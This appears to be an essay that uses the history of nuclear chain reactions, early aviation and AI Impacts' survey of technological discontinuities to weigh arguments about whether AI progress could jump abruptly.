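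With the cadmium out, the intensity doubled every minute or so. When a control strip was one centimetre from the critical position, a similar rise took about four hours. An operator could hold the pile steady by occasionally moving the strip a centimetre or two by hand. On 2 December 1942 the team ran the pile for 28 minutes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential*, and its power reached about half a watt.

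The reaction crosses a second threshold at a k of about 1.0065, where the neutrons released immediately are enough to sustain it. In a graphite pile, a generation of these neutrons takes roughly a thousandth of a second, so at a k of 1.02 the intensity would double about twenty times a second. Fermi's team could cross the first threshold safely because they stopped well short of the second. At Los Alamos in May 1946, Slotin was lowering a metal cover over a ball of plutonium by hand. He was deliberately approaching the first threshold and knew roughly where it was, but the cover slipped, and the reaction passed both thresholds before he could pull the cover away. The radiation killed him nine days later.

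### The shutdown at Hanford

Making plutonium for bombs required far more power than Chicago Pile-1 could produce. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Operations*, X-10 was initially designed for 1,000 kilowatts, and the first full-sized production reactor, the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, for 250,000 kilowatts. DuPont built the B Reactor while X-10 was running. X-10 was cooled by air and the B Reactor by water, but both split natural uranium in graphite, and X-10 had shown that such a reactor could run continuously.

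Fermi put the first piece of fuel into the B Reactor on 13 September 1944, which some accounts give as the reactor's start date. It became critical at 10:48 p.m. on 26 September, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2020). According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, it ran normally until about three in the morning, at a higher power than any earlier reactor, and then the power began to fall. The reaction had stopped by the evening of the 28th and started again the next morning.

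Bankoff (2004), who worked on the project, recalls in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* that the calculated amount of fuel needed to start the reaction was nearly right, although all the measurements behind it came from reactors at or close to zero power. But none of the calculations included a substance that the reactor would produce.

John Wheeler, a physicist who advised DuPont, worked out the cause. In Web of Stories' *That Xenon and Iodine Business*, a recorded interview, he explains that he inferred from the hours of decline and recovery that two radioactive substances were involved, a harmless "mother" and the neutron-absorbing "daughter" it turned into. Each had to last several hours. On a wall chart of atomic nuclei, he found only one pair that fitted, iodine-135 and xenon-135.

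Up to 6% of the fragments from splitting uranium are iodine-135, according to HyperPhysics' *Xenon Poisoning*. Iodine-135 decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of about 6.7 hours, and xenon-135 decays with a half-life of 9.2 hours. A xenon-135 nucleus is thousands of times as likely to absorb a passing neutron as a uranium-235 nucleus is to be split by one. In the B Reactor, xenon built up until it absorbed enough neutrons to stop the chain reaction. The reactor then made no more iodine, and once enough xenon had decayed, the reaction could start again.

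The amount of xenon depends on the power, so Chicago Pile-1 made almost none. Bankoff says that nobody could have observed the effect at earlier power levels, but Snell and Weinberg, who helped run the Oak Ridge laboratory, disagree. They write that at 500 kilowatts, xenon lowered k in X-10 by about one fortieth of a percent, which was enough to measure. Operators would have had to move the control rods by 15 inches over 20 hours to compensate. But they were already pulling the rods out routinely, because k also fell as the reactor warmed up, and nobody noticed that xenon caused part of the loss. After the shutdown at Hanford, the staff at Oak Ridge looked for the effect and saw it clearly.

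Snell and Weinberg's account is more credible because the later measurements support it. So the small reactor did show a warning sign, but it was mixed with an ordinary effect of the same kind, and nobody had a reason to separate the two.

Wheeler came closest to foreseeing the problem, since he had the mechanism right, though he did not name xenon. His job had been to think of everything that could go wrong, and according to *John Archibald Wheeler* (2019), a biographical memoir, he urged DuPont to leave room in the design for an unknown reaction product that might absorb neutrons.

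The reactor recovered because it had spare fuel tubes. The physicist Eugene Wigner had designed it with 1,500 tubes, and DuPont built it with 2,004. Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, attributes the lower number to an early uranium shortage, which had eased by the time DuPont took over. Wheeler credited the decision to add tubes to George Graves, a DuPont engineer who had questioned him about possible dangers. Weinberg also repeats a report that Fermi was the first to suggest more tubes. Bankoff credits another DuPont engineer, Hood Worthington, who added a margin of a third because chemical engineers normally did so. Some scientists complained at the time that DuPont was being too careful.

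These accounts differ on who deserves credit, but most agree that the spare tubes were there because somebody wanted a margin for error, and none says that anyone had calculated the effect of xenon. Bankoff writes that the reactor stabilized with about 1,950 tubes in use, so the margin was barely large enough. He notes that if it had been too small, the thick shielding would have made it impossible to enlarge the reactor. The reactor reached full power in February 1945, according to Reed, and Hanford sent its first plutonium to Los Alamos the same month.

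### Castle Bravo

Spare tubes protected the B Reactor against a reaction weaker than its designers expected. The reaction was much stronger than expected in the Castle Bravo test, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT) and the actual yield as 15. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons. On either account, the bomb was two to three times as powerful as predicted. The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

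The bomb was the first that the United States tested with a solid fuel, lithium deuteride. According to Brookings, 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7. The designers assumed that only the lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013). But fast neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and the extra tritium greatly increased the yield.

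Earlier bombs gave little help with this. An American test in 1952 had already reached about 10 megatons, but that device used liquid hydrogen fuel and contained no comparable mass of lithium. A much smaller experiment could in principle have helped more, because a lithium-7 nucleus responds to a fast neutron in the same way however many other nuclei surround it. Physicists at Los Alamos had spent the war measuring such properties of other materials, often on samples of a few milligrams.

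In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares Castle Bravo with an earlier calculation that turned out to be right. In 1946, physicists concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. No small test could have settled this directly, because a small fire going out does not prove that a larger one would, so they had to rely on theory. Theory failed for Castle Bravo in 1954 because such calculations must include every relevant reaction, and the bomb's designers had left one out.

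### Two different jumps

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Katja Grace, AI Impacts, 2015) distinguishes two jumps that people may have in mind when they compare AI with nuclear weapons. The first occurs in a single pile as people add material to it. Little happens until k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, reaches 1, and then the reaction sustains itself. The second occurred in the history of explosives. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 about 5 million times.

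Grace argues that explosives would have improved abruptly even without a threshold like the one in a pile. If a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of uranium, there could be no weak nuclear bombs to fill the gap between TNT and the Hiroshima bomb. But nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over those years, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress, at the old rate, each year.

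She attributes the jump mainly to the change from chemical to nuclear energy, with no source of intermediate strength. According to Reed, splitting one nucleus releases millions of times as much energy as any chemical reaction. Physicists knew this by early 1939 from work on minute quantities of uranium. That work therefore showed roughly how powerful a nuclear explosive might be, but not whether or when anyone could build one.

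Yudkowsky's argument about self-improvement depends only on the threshold in the pile. He compares k to the number of further improvements that each improvement in an AI makes possible, and this comparison would work equally well if nuclear explosives were no stronger than TNT. The jump in explosive power would be relevant if AI were about to move to a new resource as different from its present ones as uranium is from TNT, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent. Bensinger's story of the alien in 1800 is about this jump, so it may show that physics can outweigh a historical base rate, but it is not evidence that AI has a threshold like the pile's.

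The comparison with the pile gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Christiano. A pile with a k of 0.99 produces no useful power, so anyone who judged progress by useful output would have had no warning in November 1942. Yudkowsky likewise expects economic statistics to give no warning before AI takes off. But Fermi's team measured the approach to the threshold directly, and predicted which layer would make the pile critical while it still produced no useful power. Christiano thinks people can similarly measure how well AI advances AI research before it can do that research without them.

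Fermi's team had two advantages that AI developers may lack. They knew from theory which quantity would fall steadily to zero, and they were adding more of a material they had already tested. An AI developer who changes the design and training method along with the size is more like someone who switches to a different grade of graphite at every layer. The pile also shows that crossing a threshold need not lead to an immediate explosion. How quickly AI would improve beyond such a threshold would depend on how long each round of improvement took and how far above 1 the equivalent of k had risen.

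### Experts' forecasts before the first pile

Before physicists had any of these measurements, two of the most eminent doubted that people would ever release nuclear energy on a large scale. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea as "moonshine". Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1* contrasts this remark with Fermi's success less than ten years later. Fermi himself called a chain reaction a remote possibility in 1939, after the discovery of fission. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Toby Ord both use these remarks as evidence that confident experts can be badly wrong about an imminent technology.

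Michael Aird, a researcher on existential risk, agrees with much of their conclusion but thinks these examples support it only weakly. Ord himself notes that Rutherford may have been hiding his real opinion, perhaps because he saw the military danger. Leo Szilard also thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon after reading about Rutherford's speech, partly because it had annoyed him, so the story is less of a coincidence than it sounds. A critic replied that this makes forecasting look harder, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery, and Aird accepted part of this argument.

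Rutherford's remark was also a reasonable extrapolation from his small-scale results. In his experiments, a few nuclei changed at a time, and each change released a little energy without causing others. Nobody had yet seen a reaction in which one neutron produced more neutrons, so there was no k to measure.

When someone asked Fermi what he meant by a "remote possibility", he said 10%. A single forecast at those odds can't show that the forecaster was wrong. Aird treats the case mainly as a failure of communication, since most people would take "remote" to mean much less than 10%. One of his readers objected that Fermi had still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, only four years before he produced one. That is a fair point about how little anyone could know in 1939. Over the following years Fermi and others measured k in some thirty small piles, and by November 1942 he could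 predict which layer of bricks would make the large pile critical.

Aird's strongest objection is to how people find such examples. Yudkowsky, Ord and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used much the same few stories to make a point about experts. Someone who searches a century of predictions for embarrassing failures will find a few whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The stories show that a confident dismissal can be wrong, but estimating how often experts are wrong would require a sample of forecasts not chosen for their outcome.

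## Early aviation

Fermi's small piles were a good guide to the large one because graphite and uranium behaved the same way in both. Aircraft builders could not count on small and large machines behaving alike. In 1903 Samuel Langley, the astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, twice tried to launch a full-size aeroplane after years of success with small ones, and both times it fell into the Potomac River. Nine days after the second attempt, Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Ohio, made the first controlled, powered flights with a person aboard. Their 1901 glider had performed so badly that Wilbur doubted people would fly in his lifetime.

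### Langley's models

Langley's flying machines, which he called "aerodromes", each had two pairs of wings, one behind the other. On 6 May 1896 he launched Aerodrome No. 5, a 25-pound steam-driven model 13 feet long, from a catapult on top of a houseboat. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History but Didn’t Have the Right*, it flew 3,300 feet in about 90 seconds and landed gently on the water. It flew again that afternoon. *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) records that No. 6 flew about three-quarters of a mile in November at roughly 30 miles an hour. Langley wrote that no earlier flying machine had stayed up for even half a minute.

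The models also had small failures. *The “Air-Runners”*, a history of the models, explains that Langley added posts and piano wire because the wings kept bending out of shape. HistoryNet describes a launch shortly before the first success in which a bracing wire snagged on the catapult and snapped, and the wing warped. Langley blamed the snag and prepared the next model.

The flights were good evidence that heavier-than-air machines could fly. The historian Tom Crouch, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*, says they helped convince the Wrights of this when the brothers were deciding whether to enter the field. Langley had not meant the models as prototypes for anything larger. But in 1898 the US War Department offered him money for a machine that could carry a man, and he hired a young engineer, Charles Manly, to build it.

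Langley and Manly built a quarter-size version of their aeroplane with a petrol engine, mainly to check that the full-size machine would balance in the air. On 18 June 1901 it flew 150 feet and then 350 feet, the first time a petrol engine had driven an aeroplane, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Langley built a quarter-size model that flew successfully*. On 8 August 1903 it flew about 1,000 feet in 27 seconds. A workman had overfilled the fuel tank, so the engine kept losing speed, but the model stayed level. Langley and Manly reasoned that if the model flew well with the balance they had calculated, the full-size machine should too.

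### Four times the length

Suppose a builder makes every part of an aeroplane four times as long, wide and thick. The wing area grows 4 × 4 = 16 times, but the volume of material, and so the weight, grows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times. Each square foot of wing then has to carry four times the load. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine must fly twice as fast to stay up.

Langley and Manly knew this rule, which they called the "law of the cube", and tried to get around it by limiting the full-size machine to 16 times the weight of the model. They put a model and the load it could carry at 40 pounds, so the limit was 640 pounds. They allowed 200 pounds for engines, 40 for fuel and its tanks, 150 for the pilot and 250 for everything else.

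Keeping the weight down in this way makes the structure weaker. If a solid square beam becomes four times as long but only 16 times as heavy, it can be just twice as thick. Doubling the thickness makes it eight times as strong against bending. But 16 times the force acts on an arm four times as long, so the bending load is 64 times as great and the stress is eight times as high. Hollow beams and better materials can recover part of this loss, and Manly used both.

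When Manly analysed Langley's models in 1898, he found that most parts were under more stress than the material could take without bending permanently, and many were close to breaking. Langley's workers had made each part as light as possible and strengthened only those that proved too weak. A successful flight therefore showed that the parts had held, but not how close they had come to failing.

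Langley gave the weight of the finished machine as about 730 pounds, nearly 30 times that of No. 5. Each square foot of wing carried roughly twice as much weight as on No. 5. An army observer, Major Montgomery Macomb, reported that the machine's margin of safety was "exceedingly small".

Peter Jakab, a curator quoted by Smithsonian magazine, says that Langley simply scaled up his models and did not grasp how quickly the loads grow with size. The memoir suggests that this is too harsh, since Langley and Manly understood the problem of weight and redesigned many parts because of it. But they kept the models' general layout and admitted that they could not calculate the stresses on a machine in flight.

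### How a wing twists

A wing is springy. If lift acts ahead of the line about which the wing twists, tilting the front edge up slightly produces more lift, which tilts it further. When this process runs away, engineers call it divergence. *Intro to Aeroelasticity* classifies divergence as a static effect, which depends on the force of the air and the stiffness of the wing but not on vibration.

If each degree of wing tilt causes r further degrees, the total tilt is the original multiplied by 1/(1 − r), the same formula as for the neutrons in a pile below its threshold. The value of r grows with the square of the speed, and if it reaches 1, the wing twists until it breaks.

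An exact enlargement in the same materials has the same r as the model at any given speed. But an enlargement four times as long has to fly twice as fast, which makes its r four times as large. A model with an r of 0.2 would tilt only a quarter more than a rigid wing, so anyone watching it would have seen very little wrong. Its enlargement, with an r of 0.8, would tilt five times as much as a rigid wing.

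A strongly curved wing can also twist the other way, forcing its front edge down, because the air may push hardest behind the line it twists around. The front wings of Langley's large machine twisted this way at its launch in October 1903, and photographs show their rear edges bent up against the frame. But photographs of the quarter-size model in flight that August show its wings perfectly straight.

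The quarter-size model was a poor test of stiffness because its builders had made its frame much stiffer than any earlier model's. They wanted to test balance, and a stiff model was good enough for that.

Engineers can use small models to predict twisting if they scale the stiffness and weight as carefully as the shape. Wilmer Reed's *Aeroelasticity Matters* (1981) reviews two decades of such tests in a NASA wind tunnel. A model has to be as dense relative to the gas in the tunnel as the real aircraft is relative to air. NASA often used Freon, which is about four times as dense as air, so the models could be heavier and tougher. Reed reports that full-scale flights generally confirmed the predictions. For example, a one-eighth-scale model of the F-111 fighter shook in the tunnel much as the real aircraft did in hard manoeuvres.

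### The launcher or the wings

Manly piloted the full-size machine on 7 October 1903. He felt a jolt at the end of the track, and the machine plunged into the river at about 45 degrees. He told reporters that the balance, which he had based on the models, was wrong. His foreman then found a stretched metal fitting on the launching car, and Manly and Langley concluded that a post bracing the front wings had caught there and pulled the nose down.

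They repaired the machine, filed off the part they blamed and tried again on 8 December, at dusk in a gusty wind. This time the tail and rear wings collapsed as the machine left the track. The foreman had seen the tail dragging on the track just before. The machine reared up until it was vertical and fell on its back, trapping Manly under water among blocks of ice until he tore himself free. Langley's money had run out, and he never tried again.

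Langley maintained that his machine had never had a chance to fly. Zahm (1914), in *First Man Carrying Aeroplane*, defended this view and described the machine as a copy of the successful petrol model at four times the size. The Science Museum Group's *Model of Samuel Pierpoint Langley's 'Aerodrome' (1903)* still says that the full-size machine caught on the launcher at both launch attempts.

Even if the launcher was to blame, the change of size contributed. The steam models had hung beneath an overhead track. An overhead track large enough for the full-size machine would have needed a very heavy turntable, so Langley put the track underneath the machine, with a front section that dropped out of the way at the moment of release. In October, by his own account, this falling section dragged the nose down, although the new launcher had worked with the quarter-size model.

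Later engineers have mostly blamed the structure. According to a 1955 textbook on aeroelasticity, the study of how air forces bend and twist aircraft, the wings probably failed by divergence. In 1981 three NASA engineers, including Reed, tested the restored wings and thought the machine had very probably collapsed because its parts bent too far under load. Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel in 2004. They found that the wings would have twisted front edge down, that the bracing posts would have been loaded past their breaking point, and that the machine could not have flown as Langley launched it.

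In 1914 the Smithsonian had the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss restore Langley's machine, and in September it flew over a lake in New York State, as Linda Hall Library's *The Return of Langley's Aerodrome* recounts. The Smithsonian then exhibited it as the first aeroplane "capable" of flight. Orville Wright objected that Curtiss had changed far more than the floats. Curtiss had made more than 30 alterations, including stronger wing bracing, and his crew had fitted an 80-horsepower engine for the longer flights. With Langley's own engine, the machine had never stayed up for more than about five seconds. In 1915 the team returned to a single post for bracing the rear wings, close to the original arrangement, and the wings folded up on the next takeoff attempt.

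The engine test is not decisive, because the old engine was by then producing only about 35 of its original 52 horsepower and the rebuilt machine was much heavier. The 1915 collapse is stronger evidence, because it happened without Langley's catapult. The two explanations are also compatible, since a post that caught for an instant would have damaged a flimsy wing far more than a strong one. If the structure was too weak, as seems likely, the successful models were a poor guide to the full-size aircraft's strength, though a good guide to its balance.

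### The Wright brothers' gliders

Langley and Manly describe two ways to develop an aeroplane. One is to enlarge a powered model until it can carry a person, as they did. The other is to learn to control a glider and then add an engine. The Wrights took the second approach, so even their early machines were large enough to carry a pilot.

The Wright brothers designed their wings with a standard formula: lift = k × wing area × speed² × C. The constant k accounts for the pressure of the air, and C depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. They took C from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. In the summer of 1901 they tested a glider with a 22-foot span at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, and it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. It also sometimes swung the wrong way when the pilot twisted the wings to turn.

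Ken Hyde and his workshop built a modern reproduction of the Wrights' 1901 glider, which engineers tested in a full-scale wind tunnel. Its glide ratio was 3.9 at best, meaning it would have travelled 3.9 feet forward for each foot it sank. To fly level, an aeroplane needs thrust equal to its weight divided by its glide ratio. The powered Flyer of 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, so with the 1901 glider's ratio it would have needed about 190 pounds of thrust. Its engine and propellers gave about 135 pounds, which is enough only if the ratio is at least 5.6. The Wrights therefore needed better wings before an engine like theirs could sustain level flight.

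In a speech in France in 1908, Wilbur recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later, and Wilbur said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. People repeat the story because the forecast was so wrong, so Aird's warning about collections of embarrassing forecasts applies. Wilbur also made the remark when he was discouraged and told the story after he had succeeded. Still, few people alive knew more about gliders, and he could not tell from a bad result how long the problem would take to fix.

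In the autumn of 1901, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box six feet long and 16 inches square, and tested up to 200 small metal wings in it. Their balance compared the lift of each wing with the force of the same wind on flat plates, so they did not need to know the exact air speed. They also calculated from their glider measurements that k, the air-pressure coefficient in the lift equation, was about 0.0033, not the 0.005 that engineers had used for more than a century. This correction alone cut the expected lift to two-thirds of their first calculation. Most of the remaining shortfall arose because Lilienthal's figures were for a different wing shape. The tunnel tests showed that long, narrow wings worked much better than short, broad ones.

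The 1902 glider had wings 32 feet long and 5 feet from front to back, compared with 22 feet by 7 the previous year. It performed about as the brothers had calculated. They made hundreds of glides, the longest more than 600 feet, and fixed the bad turns with a movable rudder. The 1903 Flyer had a span of just over 40 feet and an engine of about 12 horsepower. On 17 December, its first flight lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, and its fourth lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet.

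The Wrights also faced growing loads. Between the 1902 glider and the Flyer, the load on each square foot of wing rose by about 70%, almost as much as it did between Langley's model and his full-size machine. But the span grew by only a quarter, and their two wings, one above the other and braced with struts and wires, formed a stiff frame like a bridge. A similar frame had already carried a person through hundreds of landings, whereas Langley's full-size machine had never been in the air before Manly climbed into it.

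The Wright brothers could learn from their 1901 glider's poor lift because they had calculated beforehand how much it should lift. From the size of the shortfall, they concluded that a basic figure was wrong, and they could measure each possible cause. Langley's successful model flights matched his expectations, so they gave him no similar reason to suspect an error.

### Thin wings and small tunnels

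Small wind tunnels misled designers for years because air's viscosity (its stickiness) affects a small, slow wing more than a large, fast one. Engineers compare the two cases using the Reynolds number, which is the air's density × its speed × the wing's length from front to back, divided by the air's viscosity. At ordinary speeds, air flows in the same pattern around two wings of the same shape if their Reynolds numbers are equal.

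In the Wrights' tunnel, a metal wing one inch from front to back in a wind of 27 miles an hour had a Reynolds number of about 20,000. The Flyer's wing was about six and a half feet from front to back and moved through the air at around 30 miles an hour, so its Reynolds number was about 1.8 million, almost 90 times as high.

At low Reynolds numbers, air breaks away easily from the surface of a thick wing, which then loses lift and gains drag. Thin, curved wings suffer less, so they looked better in early wind tunnels. Partly for this reason, most builders used thin wings until the First World War and held them in shape with outside struts and wires, which caused a good deal of drag. In 1917 researchers at Göttingen in Germany used a larger, faster tunnel and found that some thick wings performed very well. Thick wings also have room inside for deep, strong beams. The Dutch designer Anthony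 Fokker's company used thick wings on its fighters.

Building a tunnel big enough for a whole aeroplane was expensive, but engineers found that they could test a small model in compressed air instead. Compressing air to 20 times normal pressure makes it 20 times as dense and hardly affects its viscosity, so a one-twentieth-scale model tested at the real aircraft's speed has the same Reynolds number as the aircraft. The US government's aeronautics committee opened a compressed-air tunnel inside a steel tank in Virginia in the early 1920s. Replacing the air with Freon gives a smaller gain, nearly tripling the Reynolds number in the tunnel that Reed describes.

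The error did the Wrights little harm because they both tested and built thin wings. But it misled designers choosing between thin and thick wings, since thin wings did better in the small tests and thick wings did better at full size. More tests in the same tunnels would only have made designers more confident in the wrong choice. They needed to know which quantity differed between the model and the aircraft.

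### From first flight to useful aircraft

Both sides of the argument about AI use the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky relies on the first flight, which was a zero-to-one transition. Nobody had made a controlled, powered flight in an aeroplane before 17 December 1903, when the Wrights made four. He points out that none of their prototypes flew at a fifth of the Flyer's speed, but a glider has to move through the air almost as fast as a powered machine to stay up. The 1902 glider was therefore much closer to the Flyer than his remark suggests. It had nearly everything except an engine, and the brothers could estimate the thrust they would need before they had one.

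People without these measurements had very little warning. Two days after Langley's October crash, and 69 days before the Wrights flew, a New York Times editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. Langley's failure was the most public evidence available, but it was evidence about his machine rather than the one the Wrights were assembling at Kitty Hawk.

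Christiano relies on the years that followed. The Flyer never flew again after a gust wrecked it on the day of its first flights. In October 1905 an improved version flew 24 miles in 39 minutes. After trials at Fort Myer, Virginia, that began in 1908, the US Army bought a Wright machine, which Abbott's *Relations between Wright Brothers and Smithsonian* (1928) describes as the first aeroplane any government bought for military use. The first scheduled passenger airline opened in Florida in 1914, carried one passenger at a time, and closed after a few months. Airlines did not begin to make money from passengers alone until the mid-1930s, with the Douglas DC-3. Macomb had expected such a gap, writing in January 1904 that even if Langley's machine flew, a useful one would probably take experts years of further work.

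Aviation therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that something can become possible suddenly, and Christiano's view that it can become important slowly. It is less helpful on Soares's question of whether AI has already had its equivalent of the first aeroplane flight. If it has, the long period of improvement may be well under way. If that moment is still to come, Christiano's part of the comparison holds only if the first AI of the new kind is as feeble as the Flyer, which could carry one man for less than a minute. Yudkowsky expects a shorter gap between AI becoming possible and becoming important, mainly because an AI might help to design its successor, whereas people had to make every improvement to the aeroplane themselves.

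## How often technologies jump, and what small jumps say about large ones

Nuclear weapons and the first aeroplane are famous partly because they came suddenly, so they cannot show how common sudden progress is. AI Impacts surveyed other technologies to find out, mainly to judge how likely AI is to make a large jump. The latest version of the survey covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis.

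### How AI Impacts chose and measured its trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. For each suggestion, the researchers looked for a quantity that people might care about and that had a usable historical record. They had not finished investigating about fifty of the suggestions, often because they could not find data.

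A sample chosen this way contains more jumps than a random one would, so AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The researchers may also have missed some jumps because they followed some trends for only a short period, but this error is smaller.

The researchers compared each new data point with the trend so far. If progress seemed to have become permanently faster, they started a new trend, but usually only after two jumps in a row. They counted both large jumps, of at least 100 years of progress, and moderate ones, of 10 to 100 years.

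They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them large. Most of these stood out against records too short or patchy to support a firm forecast. Only 20 were robust, and 14 were both large and robust. Some events appear in several trends, so these 14 jumps came from ten events, which Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, built around 2650 BC
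- the steamship Great Eastern, completed in 1858
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, and the second, in 1866
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of 1918 that fired shells 25 miles into the air
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge in New York, in 1931
- nuclear weapons, in 1945
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957
- a material that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin (about −180 °C), in 1987

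Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust jump. On average, a trend had about a one in 1,000 chance of such a jump in any year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress. Grace concluded that large jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not very common. She expected the data to contain many small errors, but would have been surprised if corrections changed the list of ten by more than three entries.

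### How the choice of measure changes the size

The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts compared it with the growth of Royal Navy warships and calculated a jump of around 400 years. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, put the jump at about 40 years in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He measured length, and the ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors. He then counted the years until a longer ship appeared in 1899. Grace also points out that the growth of warships had been accelerating. Someone in 1858 who expected this acceleration to continue would have considered the ship only 11 to 13 years early.

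The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on which earlier period is used for comparison. The Eiffel Tower was 131 metres taller than the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. At the average rate at which record heights had risen since prehistoric times, that was more than 9,000 years of progress. But the height of the tallest structures standing had been rising quickly since the 1870s, and at that rate the jump was 54 years of progress.

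Narrow measures jump more easily than broad ones. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures how fast a 140-character message could cross the ocean, and finds that the first telegraph cable produced a jump of 2,085 years. But Grace notes that this cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses a broader measure, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance, and finds no jump of ten years or more between 1840 and 2015.

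A jump can also occur when a steadily improving technology first becomes able to compete for a record. Aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The first to do it averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Similarly, a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, and the first one to cross was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace argues that anyone who had compared the trends in rocket and aircraft speed could have forecast this jump. The forecast would have relied on the steady improvement of rockets, which the transatlantic record did not include.

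AI Impacts also found fewer jumps in measures closer to a product's purpose. Sixteen of its trends tracked features such as ship size, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six tracked how well a product did its job, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and these averaged 0.3 jumps, none of them large. This fits Christiano's claim that people have already found most of the easy gains in anything they value highly, but six trends are too few to establish it.

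### Trends that jumped more than once

Fourteen of the 38 trends had at least two jumps, so they offer a direct check on whether smaller jumps come before larger ones. Six of them show how varied the pattern is:

| Trend | Jumps in order, in years of progress | Did a smaller jump come before the largest? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,465 (1493), 2,085 (1858), 1,335 (1866) | Yes |
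| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 1,465 (1493), 10 (1884), 351 (1919), 19 (1938), 25 (1945), about 500 (1957) | No |
| Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 1,032 (1784), 1,693 (1803), 227 (1918), 120 (1942), 11 (1944), 35 (1957) | Yes |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | 14 (1941), 26 (1986), 140 (1987), 10 (1987) | Yes |
| Slowing of light in a material | 22 (1995), 37 (1999) | Yes |
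| Height of the tallest building | 383 (1908), 320 (1909), 10 (1931), 13 (2004), 90 (2009) | No |

In nine of the fourteen trends, a smaller jump came before the largest. Chance alone would produce about eleven such trends, so this count doesn't support the idea that small jumps warn of large ones. If a trend's k jumps come in random order, the chance that the largest is not first is (k − 1)/k, or five in six for a trend with six jumps. Adding these chances across all fourteen trends gives the figure of about eleven.

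This comparison is rough. Several of the trends overlap, since three of them measure the height of structures in slightly different ways. AI Impacts also measures each jump against the earlier rate of progress, which includes any previous jumps, so later jumps look smaller. And many of the jumps are doubtful. The 1493 entries, for example, compare Columbus's second voyage with his first, and two voyages are too few to establish a trend.

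Only two trends had more than one jump that was both large and robust. For short messages, the larger jump came in 1858 and the smaller in 1866. For military payloads, the smaller jump came with the 1919 flight and the larger with the missile in 1957. The survey therefore has one case of each order, which is too few to show whether smaller jumps tend to come before larger ones.

Even the ranking of the two telegraph jumps depends on the measure. The first cable raised the effective speed of a short message from about 14 knots to 455, a factor of 32. The second raised it to about 35,000 knots, a further factor of 78. The second jump was larger by this comparison, and it counts as fewer years of progress only because the first cable had made earlier progress look much faster.

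The first cable was a precursor of the second and showed that a telegraph could work across an ocean, but it gave little idea of when a lasting cable would follow. It failed within weeks. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) attributes the failure to disagreement among the people in charge about how signals travel through very long cables. Finding support took up most of the next eight years, and in 1865 a new cable broke after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it.

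Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are a better example of a small jump being a sign of a large one to come. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that reached about 35 kelvin. This was only a 26-year jump, but it greatly surprised theorists and led researchers to look at similar materials. One of these passed 90 kelvin the following year, a jump of 140 years. The first ceramic belonged to a new and unexplored family of materials, and this was a better clue that more would follow than the temperature it reached, which did not show how far the others would go.

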